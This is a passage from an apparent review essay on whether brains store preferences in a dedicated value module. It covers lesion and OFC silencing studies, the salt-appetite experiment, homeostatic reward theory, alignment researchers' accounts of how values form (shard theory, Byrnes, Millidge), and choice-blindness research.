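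| Other frontal damage | 1 of 30 | 9.1% | 0.07 |
| Healthy | 5 of 60 | 5.7% | 0.09 |

No one with ventromedial damage failed the test in any category, though one patient's choices between gambles came right up to the threshold. Three patients individually made significantly more cyclical choices than healthy people, but their repeated choices passed in all three categories. So the older studies had probably mistaken changeable preferences for circular ones. Healthy people failed more often than the patients, almost always on gambles. Perhaps some of them used rules like the priority heuristic, which can lead to circular choices.

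The last column of the table comes from an evidence accumulation model that Yu and colleagues fitted to people's choices and response times. Only the noise setting differed between the groups. The patients built up evidence for the better option at the same average rate as everyone else, but with more random variation. The high count of cyclical choices in people with other frontal damage is harder to explain, because their decisions were no noisier than healthy people's. Yu and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest it may come from including gambles, since other frontal areas are involved in decisions about risk.

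Of the three ways to break a value table, the patients' choices most resemble a table that the planner reads with extra noise. But the test can't show that a table exists. The model allows a different ranking for every choice, so someone who constructed a new orderly ranking each time would also pass. Yu and colleagues also point out that the damaged region might help people repeat an earlier preference, for example by remembering what they chose last time, rather than calculate values.

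### Adding value with an electrode

Brain injuries are rarely confined to one region, and patients live with the damage for years before researchers test them. In animals, researchers can disturb a region for a second or two and compare the choices the animals make with and without the disturbance.

In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed electric current into the OFC of monkeys choosing between two juices. Current can bias a decision if it raises the activity of the neurons that favour one option. But neurons for different juices are mixed together in the OFC, so an electrode excites both sets.

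The researchers got round this by using the way offer value cells adapt to the range of offers. Each extra spike stands for more juice when the range is large. If a current adds the same number of spikes to the cells for both juices, it might add the equivalent of one drop to the juice with the small range and two drops to the juice with the large range. The monkey should therefore lean towards the juice with the larger range.

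Two monkeys' choices shifted as predicted when they received a current of 50 microamps for the second in which the offers were on the screen. Across 96 sessions, the bigger the difference between the two ranges, the more the current shifted their choices. The correlation was moderate (at least 0.34), but the prediction was specific, and a general disturbance seems unlikely to have produced this pattern.

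A stronger current, of 100 microamps or more, had a different effect. In this experiment the monkeys saw the offers one at a time, and the current made them less likely to choose whichever offer was on the screen when it was applied, as if it had interfered with working out what that offer was worth. Current during the second offer, when the monkeys could first compare the two, also made their choices more variable, so it may have disrupted the comparison too. But a strong current can also affect nerve fibres that run past the electrode to other regions.

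In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) applied a very weak current of 5 to 15 microamps, which should have stayed within the orbitofrontal cortex. Two monkeys choosing between juices were less consistent in 42 sessions with current during the second offer, but not in 49 sessions with current during the first. The current did not change the average exchange rate between the juices, slow the monkeys down or make them fall back on habits such as repeating their last choice. Oddly, medium currents of 25 and 50 microamps had not made choices more variable. The researchers speculate that very weak current mainly excites cells that inhibit their neighbours.

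These experiments are the best evidence that value signals in the OFC influence choice rather than just accompany it, but they don't show that the OFC stores what the monkey wants. In the planning agent's terms, the researchers changed a number while the planner was using it, which would affect the decision wherever the number came from.

### Switching the OFC off in rodents

Stimulating a region can show that it influences choice, but researchers have to silence the region to find out whether choice depends on it. In rodents, they can use a virus to make neurons in one area sensitive to light, then use light to silence those neurons.

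When Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the lateral part of the OFC in mice that were choosing between juices, the exchange rate between the juices shifted erratically and choices became more variable. The mice fell back on simple habits, such as licking on the same side or picking the juice they had picked last time.

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found no such effect in rats. Six rats chose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. In half the trials, light silenced the medial OFC from the start of the trial until the rat chose by touching a screen. Over 50 sessions, silencing changed the average exchange rate between two flavours by 0.3%, and the experiment could have detected a change of about 10%. Silencing did not make choices more variable either.

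The rats also passed the kind of exchange-rate test that would help settle whether Ana has a common scale. Their exchange rates for three flavours of food pellet, measured two at a time, were roughly consistent with one another whether or not the medial OFC was working. Because all the options were food, we can't tell from this result whether rats can compare food with rest or safety.

The lack of effect wasn't due to a failure of the method. When Gardner and colleagues silenced the same region in four of these rats during a different task, where each pellet took more lever presses than the last, the rats gave up sooner. In the group's earlier experiment on the lateral OFC, choices between pellets had also stayed the same.

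Five years later, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, got the opposite result, also in rats. The rats chose between blackcurrant and lemon drinks, and patterns on a screen showed the flavour and amount on offer on each side. Silencing the ventrolateral part of the OFC in 12 rats while they looked at the options made them less likely to take the larger drink. A rat's preference for one flavour over the other normally lasted for months, but preferences measured with the OFC silenced were unrelated to the same rats' normal ones.

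Noisier choices make a preference harder to measure, which might partly explain this. But silencing the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper region that receives signals from the OFC, also made rats worse at picking the larger drink, without changing their flavour preferences. Silencing only the fibres from the OFC to this region had the same effects. The OFC may therefore affect choices about flavour through another route.

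Gore and colleagues also gave the rats a task with no choice in it. A single pattern appeared, and the rat had to poke its nose into a port to get the drink. Rats normally respond faster when a larger drink is on offer, and they still did so with the OFC silenced. They must therefore still have known what the patterns meant and still have wanted more drink. Silencing the OFC impaired their ability to choose between options but left their wanting intact.

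### Learning what to expect

Besides guiding choices, value signals may also help an animal learn, by letting it compare what it expected with what it got and revise its expectations. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) used a two-step task to separate this learning from choosing.

A rat first chose one of two ports. One led to the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, and the other did the reverse. The rat could not choose between the outcome ports. One gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swapped. The rat therefore chose between the first two ports but had to learn which outcome port was more likely to give water.

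Of 477 recordings from single neurons or small clusters in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), 36% tracked how likely the current outcome port was to give water. Only 7% tracked the difference in value between the two options, and 13% tracked the value of the option the rat had chosen. In nine rats, silencing the OFC at the outcome port weakened the influence of past rewards on the next choice. Silencing it while the rats were choosing had no detectable effect.

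Silencing the OFC did not make the rats ignore the reward they had just received. It reduced the influence of the two rewards before that. Miller and colleagues explain this with a learning rule in which V is the old estimate for a port, R is 1 if the rat gets water and 0 if it doesn't, and m is the average chance of water:

new V = a × V + b × R + (1 − a − b) × m

With a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and m = 0.5, a visit without water leaves a port with a good record (V = 0.8) at 0.45 and one with a bad record (V = 0.2) at 0.15, a gap of 0.30. If silencing the OFC cuts a to 0.1, the two ports end up at 0.33 and 0.27, a gap of 0.06. Past rewards then barely affect the estimate, but a new reward would still add 0.4. The rats' behaviour matched this version of the model better than versions in which silencing weakened the effect of the new reward or made choices noisier.

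The paper's title is slightly stronger than its evidence. In reviews published alongside it, referees asked Miller and colleagues to soften the claim that choice doesn't need the OFC, and one pointed out that the signal about the options was weak but present. The experiment is also weak evidence about wants, because the only reward was a drop of water of fixed size. An estimate of 0.8 was therefore a belief about how often a port gave water, which in the planning agent would be part of the world model.

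### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the conflict may come from differences between species. Monkey OFC neurons mostly represent goods, whereas Gore and colleagues found that rat OFC neurons mainly represented what was on each side and which side the rat chose. But species differences can't explain all of it, because Gardner's and Gore's experiments both used rats choosing between flavours and had opposite results.

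The researchers also silenced different parts of the OFC, and these may do different jobs. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* describes an area at the outer edge of the monkey OFC that links each reward to the choice that earned it. Monkeys with damage there tend to repeat a choice if rewards have been plentiful overall, even if that choice didn't produce them. Miller and colleagues suggest that the rodent OFC may combine functions that primates divide between the OFC and this neighbouring area, which might be why the OFC looked so important for learning in their rats.

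Training is a likely reason the two rat studies had different results. Gardner's rats had practised choosing between pairs of pellets for weeks and could have learned a rule for each pair. Gore's rats trained with one pattern at a time and saw pairs only in the test sessions, so they had less chance to learn such rules. If this is right, the OFC matters most when an animal has to work out a choice rather than follow a well-practised rule. Researchers could test this by training one group of rats each way and silencing the same part of the OFC in both groups.

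Other regions may also be able to perform the same function. Gardner and colleagues think several circuits can guide a simple choice, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the striatum and hippocampus help patients compensate for ventromedial damage. Half of those patients had lived with their injuries for more than ten years, long enough for the brain to reorganise. Gardner's rats lost the medial OFC for only a few seconds at a time, so any backup circuit must already have been in place.

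A backup source of value estimates would also reconcile the monkey results with Gardner's. A planner that gets the same estimate from two sources can manage without one of them, but a wrong estimate from either would still make its decisions worse. Silencing the OFC removes a source, while stimulating it may supply a wrong estimate. The OFC could therefore influence choices without being necessary for them.

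These results count against a single value table in the vmPFC or OFC, because losing it should have left Yu's patients with no preferences between chocolate bars, and they still had some. The results don't rule out a value module spread over several regions, which would still work after the loss of one.

### Carrying a value signal without storing the wants

People with anorexia nervosa offer a different kind of test, because their wants have changed a great deal without any known injury to a value region. Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues (2025), in *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice*, scanned 30 women and girls in hospital with anorexia and 29 healthy ones. Each participant rated 60 foods from 0 to 10, then chose between pairs of them, knowing that she would get her choice from one of the trials as a snack.

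Unlike the healthy group, the patients chose low-fat foods and avoided high-fat ones, but the two groups otherwise decided in much the same way. Both usually chose the food they had rated higher, and both were faster and more consistent when the ratings were further apart. An evidence accumulation model fitted both groups equally well, with no detectable difference in its settings. The groups also performed similarly when judging whether a display had more blue or yellow dots. These results closely resemble what we would see from a planning agent if the numbers in its value table changed and its planner stayed the same.

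vmPFC activity rose weakly with the average value of the two foods on offer, measured by each person's own ratings, and the researchers found no difference between patients and healthy participants. If the activity held a fixed list of which foods are good, it should have differed between the groups. Suppose a patient rates a salad 9 and a brownie 1, and a healthy participant does the reverse. Each person's vmPFC would respond more to the food that person rated higher. The region carries a signal of how good the food is for that person, but we can't tell from the signal why the patient rated the salad a 9.

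The evidence for a shared signal is weak. Even with both groups combined, the range of plausible values just included zero, and the estimated difference between the groups was so uncertain that the true difference could be larger than the signal itself. The pandemic also kept the researchers from recruiting the planned 45 people per group. A shared signal also doesn't mean that the brain stores food preferences outside the vmPFC. The analysis measured how strongly the region responded overall, so it would have given the same result if individual cells there held each person's likes and dislikes.

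The striatum did differ between patients and healthy participants. It was more active when patients took longer to choose between foods, and this link was stronger for food than for the dots. Healthy participants showed no such pattern. Muratore and colleagues suggest that patients draw on different evidence when they think about food, but can't say whether this is a cause of the illness or a result of it. The patients' beliefs may have changed along with their wants. Someone who expects a brownie to have terrible consequences might avoid it even if her basic wants were the same as anyone else's.

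To show that a brain region stores preferences, researchers would need to find that damage there gave someone new preferences as stable as the old ones. Messimeris and colleagues mention one result that comes close. Patients with vmPFC damage weighed the features of artworks, such as what a picture depicts and how it makes them feel, differently from other people. But in another study, patients with vmPFC damage weighed the features of houses normally, which is surprising if the region stores preferences in general.

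## Is there a separate source of reward beneath learned preferences?

Even if preferences are spread across the brain, as the experiments on damaged and silenced regions suggest, they could still share a source. Nobody has to learn that sugar tastes good or that a burn hurts. Perhaps a compact, partly innate system turns such events into a reward signal that trains everything else a person wants. Such a system would be a kind of value module, although it would be the source of a person's wants rather than the place where they are stored.

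Researchers can look for a separate source of reward by changing what an animal's body needs without teaching the animal anything. If the animal's behaviour adjusts at once, something must be combining what it has learned with a separate measure of what is good for it now.

### Filling up on one food

The standard method is outcome devaluation, which researchers used in the lever experiments with rats. They can make a food less appealing by pairing it with illness or by letting the animal eat as much of it as it likes. Often the animal has learned two actions that bring different foods, and researchers devalue only one of the foods. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it adjusts to the change and habitual if it does not.

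As in the lever experiments, researchers usually deliver no food during the test. Otherwise, an animal might work less just because it had learned that the action now brought disappointing food.

Monkeys pass a version of this test. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* (2021) describes experiments in which monkeys choose between two objects with different foods underneath. After eating one food until they want no more of it, healthy monkeys switch to objects that cover the other food. This depends on the OFC working together with the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe.

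*Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* (Reber, Feinstein and colleagues, 2017) tested six people with vmPFC damage, along with healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) describes the procedure. Participants learned that one key brought a sweet snack from a vending machine and another brought a savoury snack they liked equally well. They collected as much of each as they wanted. The researchers then gave them a bowl of one snack and told them to eat as much as they could. Finally, participants used the keys again, knowing they would have to eat whatever they collected.

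Healthy people and the temporal lobe patients now chose the key for that snack less often. The vmPFC patients chose it just as often as before, although they too said they found the snack less desirable. They had learned normally which key brought which snack. In the planning agent's terms, the number for that food had fallen but the choice of action had not changed.

So the vmPFC does not seem necessary for people to rate a food lower when they are full. This is consistent with a separate source of reward elsewhere in the brain, but a rating is weak evidence of appetite, because someone who has just finished a large bowl of crisps can work out that she ought to want fewer.

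Manohar and Akam point out that the test also had a flaw. The machines kept delivering snacks, so healthy participants could have learned during the test that one key now brought something they didn't want. The patients may have failed because they were slow to relearn, which would fit with the trouble such patients have when the rewards for two options are swapped. Manohar and Akam suggest repeating the test with all snacks held back until the end.

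Six patients is also a very small sample, but other people show the same split between rating and acting. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* (2022) reports this split in some people with persistent psychosis, who rated the devalued food lower and remembered which action brought it, yet did not adjust their actions. Their ratings fell less than other people's, but this did not explain the failure. They may not bring the outcome to mind before acting. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain* (2025), Stein, Ruge and colleagues scanned 59 healthy people and found that activity in the left prefrontal cortex reflected the outcome they were about to get. The more clearly activity in part of this area reflected the outcome, the more people adjusted to devaluation. Stein and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

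### From disgust to craving

Most animals have eaten many times both when hungry and when full, so they could adjust after a meal by remembering how food tasted in each state. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) kept rats from relying on such memories by putting them into a bodily state that was new to them.

Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube would squirt salt water into their mouths, about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

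The researchers then gave the rats two injections that made their bodies react as if they were severely short of salt. The next day, the salt lever came out again, but without any salt water. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared that day. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Five days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the researchers tested them again and found that the lever had lost much of its attraction.

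The rats seem to have remembered only what the lever signalled and worked out its value from their current need. If they had stored one value for the lever, it would have been strongly negative, and they would have kept away until they found out that salt now tasted good. Their knowledge of the lever was therefore separate from whatever made salt good or bad, as a value module requires. But one fixed value for salt would not have been enough either. The rats needed something more like a rule, under which salt is normally bad but good when the body is short of it.

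Robinson and Berridge call the pull of such a cue "wanting", and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the taste itself. They infer liking from how an animal moves its face and paws. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after tasting something pleasant, and gape after tasting something disgusting. In an earlier review, *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson concluded that the brain chemical dopamine is responsible for wanting, but not for liking or for learning about rewards.

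If wanting and liking depend on different mechanisms, it is unclear which of the two a value module would store. A person could also want something out of proportion to the pleasure it brings, and Robinson and Berridge suggest that addiction works this way. If a change in the brain's state can make rats crave something disgusting, it might produce far stronger cravings for a drug that was pleasant to begin with. Their experiment involved no drugs, so this remains a suggestion.

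The salt experiment separates present wanting from past liking, but it doesn't itself show wanting without liking. More than 80% of the rats also made liking movements near the end of the lever's appearances, before they had tasted the salt again, so wanting and liking rose together.

To explain the result, Robinson and Berridge use this formula for how much an animal wants what a cue signals:

wanting = (r + log κ) + γ × V

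Here r is the learned value, κ depends on the current state of the brain, and the last term is the value of what follows, discounted because it comes later. In the state in which the animal learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2, nothing follows it, and κ rises to 50, wanting becomes about +1.9.

If κ were the same for every cue, a rise to 50 would also have taken the third lever from 0 to about 3.9, but the rats continued to ignore that lever. The factor therefore has to apply only to cues for salt, and the theory still needs a way to match cues to needs.

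### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, provide one by defining reward in terms of the body. The body has to keep its temperature, blood sugar, salt and so on close to certain levels, called set-points. Drive, in their theory, is a measure of how far the body is from all of them:

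D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H is the body's current state, hᵢ is the current level of one quantity, such as salt, and hᵢ* is its set-point. The exponents m and n control how quickly drive grows as the body moves away from its set-points. If an outcome changes the body by an amount K, its reward is the resulting drop in drive:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4 and m = 2, and only salt out of balance, drive is the square of the shortage. The same two units of salt then have very different rewards:

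| Shortage of salt | Drive before | Drive after 2 units | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 units | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Salt that a rat finds punishing when it has enough becomes rewarding when it runs short, without any new learning. If the rat in the top row is also 4 units short of water, the reward for the salt drops from 12 to about 6, because most of the drive that remains comes from thirst. This fits evidence that one strong need weakens the appeal of whatever would satisfy another. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that if an animal gives less weight to the future than to the present, the same behaviour collects the most reward and keeps the animal closest to its set-points.

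Drive can't fall until the body has absorbed the food, but food is rewarding as soon as an animal tastes it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates K from taste and smell. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not a key that delivered it straight to their stomachs, although that water would have relieved their thirst just as well. The proposal could also explain the appeal of saccharin, because its sweetness would make the brain overestimate how much good it does the body.

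Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* that this estimate starts from an innate value and improves with experience. Rats short of sodium initially treat lithium chloride like table salt, because the two taste alike. The researchers fitted a version of the model to rats' drinking behaviour, then found that its learning signals also resembled the rats' dopamine responses. The match with dopamine is the better evidence, because they had not fitted the model to the dopamine data.

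This theory describes something close to a value module. The set-points are separate from anything the animal knows about levers, and drive puts hunger and thirst on one scale. But to use them, the animal also has to predict what the lever brings and then work out the reward from its current needs, as one version of the model does. If it had stored only a learned value for approaching the lever, it would have stayed away on the day of the test.

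The theory also covers only bodily needs. Later work such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) extends it to longer periods but still deals only with eating. Nobody has identified a set-point for fairness or achievement, so a theory of reward also has to explain how people develop such aims from needs like hunger.

### From bodily needs to personal values

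Several writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed explanations. They study the brain because it is a working example of a system that acquires human values.

Steven Byrnes, in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, divides the brain into two parts. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of innate circuits, including some for hunger, thirst and salt. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, builds an understanding of the world. The steering subsystem has no access to most of that understanding and receives only simple forecasts, such as "salt is coming" or "nausea is coming", along with a general forecast of how good the current thought will prove. It compares these forecasts with the state of the body and returns a signal for or against whatever the animal is thinking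 of doing.

Byrnes thinks the rats made the same forecast when they saw the lever before and after the injections, and only their innate response to that forecast changed. He has to explain why rats often fail a very similar test. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty, without delivering either reward. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk sugar water when thirsty before the training pressed the lever much more.

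According to Byrnes, the untrained rats had all the information they needed, but it was split between two subsystems. The learning subsystem held the expectation of sugar water, and the steering subsystem held the rule that drinking is good when thirsty. The forecast that should have connected them was too weak, because specific forecasts weaken with delays and extra steps before the outcome. The salt water had come as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

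Another result from these experiments supports the idea. Rats that had learned to press the lever when hungry still pressed it often when full, but they seldom opened the flap in front of the food, so their lack of appetite affected only the last step. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning, he went looking for watermelon and felt no nausea until he saw the stalls.

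In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and a colleague kept salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, while the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For other rats, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. When the researchers made the rats short of salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Byrnes thinks the cage reminded the rats of salt and made them generally eager to act, and the lever was the obvious target. If so, a need can energise an animal without directing it to what would satisfy the need.

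Byrnes acknowledges that these experiments leave room for other explanations. Robinson and Berridge's rats might have been slightly short of salt at some point and tasted a little in their feed, so they could have learned the rule without an innate circuit. He also wrote in January 2026 that he had oversimplified how specific forecasts fade. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt queasy just thinking about it.

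Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put less weight on innate circuits and more on personal history. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, summarises their theory. They describe values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which grow out of rewarding events. Suppose Ana tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile activates her reward circuits, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend. After enough of these events, she has a friendship shard, which favours spending time with friends whenever an opportunity comes up. In this theory, her decisions come from many such influences, which grow stronger or weaker with the situation, and no central table assigns friendship a number.

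*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. However, the theory doesn't deal with top-down influences such as reasoning, which could make values less tied to particular situations. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book may turn down meat from that day on at home, in restaurants and at her parents' house, without needing separate rewards in each place.

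Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks language and culture play the main role in forming values. In his view, children learn concepts such as fairness largely by absorbing how the people around them talk, much as a language model learns from text. Reward then attaches good or bad feelings to some of these concepts, and the feelings spread to others that often occur alongside them. If Ana feels good about honesty and keeps hearing honesty and hard work praised together, she will start to feel good about hard work. Innate drives still matter, especially when people are hungry or in danger. But people with comfortable lives get few strong signals from their drives, so they fall back on their culture's ideas about what they should do. Millidge calls his account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

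All three accounts combine innate rewards with a great deal of learning, but they differ on what the innate part does in adults. For Byrnes, it keeps evaluating each thought as it occurs, so a change in the body can immediately reverse what a person wants. In shard theory, it mainly trains influences that then guide choices by themselves. For Millidge, it is only loosely connected to most of the values people talk about.

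The salt experiment favours Byrnes. No rewarding event had ever strengthened the rats' tendency to approach the lever, so a shard of the kind CHAI describes can't explain why they approached it. Pope and Turner could reply that a craving for salt is an innate reaction and not a value. Habits fit shard theory better. Past rewards have made pressing a lever attractive to an overtrained rat in that setting, so it keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. But Byrnes can explain habits too. If Ana often walks to a shelf to get sweets, the appeal of the sweets gradually transfers to the walk, and she may end up at the shelf without thinking of sweets.

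Cue-approach training is a problem for any theory in which reward does all the training. It changed people's choices between snacks for months without rewarding them or telling them anything new about the snacks. Pressing the button in time may have been rewarding in itself, but the effect might also come from attention or association alone, which would fit Millidge's view.

Evidence on culture is less clear. Children's personal values tended to strengthen when their peers held the same ones, as Millidge would expect, but emigrants' values changed only slightly. He could say that emigrants had already learned their concepts in childhood. Twin studies generally found that family environment mattered less than genes, but they compare people who grew up speaking the same language in the same country, so they can't measure how much of what those people share comes from their culture.

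### Same drives, different lives

Suppose somebody could copy Ana's reward source into another mind. Whether that mind would share her values depends on how much those values came from her history.

Two people with identical reward sources can learn to value different activities. Suppose Ana and Ben each get a reward of 1 when friends are pleased with them, and each reward moves the learned value of what they were doing a fifth of the way from its current level towards 1. Ana's friends are climbers, and after ten successful trips with them, climbing has a value of 0.89 for her. Ben's friends play board games, so after ten evenings with them, games have a value of 0.89 for him, and climbing is still at 0 because he has never tried it. A child with the same reward source who grew up among singers would come to value singing, although the source contains nothing about songs, climbing or games.

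Moving Ben to Ana's town might not make him more like her. If he always chooses the activity he values most, he will look for people to play games with. The climbers would be as pleased with him as they are with Ana if he joined them, but he never does. Early differences can therefore last even when two people have the same drives and the same surroundings.

Pope makes a similar argument in an online discussion, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* He thinks people with identical reward circuits would still end up with very different values, because different strategies had brought them reward. He also suggests that the brain circuits behind our values tend to preserve themselves. This, he says, is why most people dislike the idea of having their reward circuits stimulated directly, since their current values would no longer control what they did.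 Another participant called that claim "pretty strong". Ben's example doesn't depend on it, because he keeps his values by never trying the alternative.

Studies of identical twins come closest to testing this. Identical twins should have very similar innate reward systems, and most grow up in the same home, yet their personal values differ. Genes account for only part of the differences in values between people, and even that part need not come from reward, since genes also affect how people learn and how others treat them. But these studies measure only what makes people different. If everyone has the same innate liking for company, it could underlie everyone's values without accounting for any of the differences.

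Copying would work much better for bodily needs. A mind with Ana's set-points would look for food when hungry and salt when short of it, wherever it lived, provided it could learn where to find them. It would probably also enjoy a friend's smile, if that response is innate. But to make it care about climbing, someone would have to copy what Ana has learned or give it friends who climb.

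## Do people carry a model of values apart from what makes them choose?

Ana's friends can tell a stranger that she loves climbing without having copied anything she has learned. People also describe themselves, much as the rule agent could carry a note about hot meals. Such a description might be a separate model of values, even if their choices don't come from one.

### How people work out what others want

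Jara-Ettinger (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, proposes that people assume from an early age that others act to get the most reward for the least cost. In its simplest form, the utility of taking an action A to bring about a situation S is

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

where R is the reward and C is the cost. An observer who sees the action can work backwards to the rewards and costs that would explain it.

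Suppose there are crackers on the table and cookies on a high shelf, and climbing up costs Ben 3 units. If he climbs, he must like cookies at least 3 units more than crackers. If he takes a cracker, an observer learns less, because Ben might prefer crackers, like cookies only slightly more, or be a poor climber. The observer can find out more by putting the cookies on the table. If Ben now takes one, he probably liked cookies better before, but not enough to climb for them. In *I’d do anything for a cookie (but I won’t do that)*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that children reason about costs and rewards in this way, and understand that some are the same for everyone while others differ between people. Experiments with young children and adults support the theory.

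An observer also has to consider what Ben believes. In an example from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that is what the can contains. Suppose people misread such labels one time in five. If Ben is a stranger who is equally likely to want either fish, the two explanations have these weights:

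wants anchovies and read the label correctly: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

wants tuna and misread the label: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

So there is an 80% chance that he wants anchovies. But if the observer knows Ben well and starts with only a 5% chance that he wants anchovies, the weights become 0.04 and 0.19. The chance then rises to about 17%, and she should tell him to check the label.

This kind of reasoning separates wants from beliefs by design, so its success doesn't show that they are separate in the person observed. A colleague who applied it to the rule agent would conclude that the agent liked hot meals, and her predictions would nearly always be right, even though the agent has no wants. Such a description can still be useful in new situations. Ana's colleague could use one to pick a restaurant for her in a city neither has visited, whether or not the description matches any component of Ana's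 mind.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

People have much more information about themselves than any observer does. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test whether people can explain their own choices well. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the pairs, he secretly handed over the photograph the participant had rejected.

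People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including swaps that people later said they had suspected, the total was no more than 26%. People who could look at the faces for as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but detection was no higher when the two faces were very different. Johansson and Hall called this failure to notice "choice blindness."

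The reasons people gave after a swap were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for their real choices. Some were based on a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde, so they can't have been why the person chose the original face. Other reasons fitted only the original, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. So people sometimes remembered something about their choice, and sometimes made up an explanation from the picture in front of them.

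Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people routinely invent explanations, even for choices they really made. The similarity between the two sets of reasons is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. People might usually know why they chose something and improvise only when what they know doesn't fit the choice they're asked to explain.

Preferences between strangers' faces may not matter much to people, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have strongly agreed that the government should be permitted to do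 so.

Participants corrected about 47% of the reversals of their answers, including those they said afterwards had felt wrong. However, 69% of people accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of an opinion they had given minutes before. The accepted reversals moved answers by 4.4 points on average, and even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale, nearly a third of reversals went uncorrected. People who said they had strong moral views in general were no better at catching the changes.

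Hall and colleagues are reluctant to call an attitude unreal just because a person will accept its opposite. By that standard, about half of Swedes would have no attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

People might also notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with 64 people, who made choices on a computer that showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps when they happened. When they looked at all the pairs again later, they picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the pairs with no swap.

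Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened after unreported swaps as well as reported ones. Some said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake. Others assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

The second experiment used faces, as Johansson and Hall had done, and its results were less clear. The 23 participants later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. But they also failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had reported, so this test misses many swaps that people noticed. If people remember a swap equally well whether or not they report it, they had noticed roughly half of the unreported swaps, after allowing for wrong guesses.

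People suspect a computer error more easily than a sleight of hand, so these figures may not apply to the original experiments. But people may also hesitate to contradict an experimenter face to face. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. The early experiments therefore probably overstated how often people fail to notice the swaps.

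Even so, the reasons people give are poor evidence of why they chose, whether or not they believe those reasons. Ten of the people who chose between photographs never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. They knew it was the wrong picture but could still explain why they had picked it.

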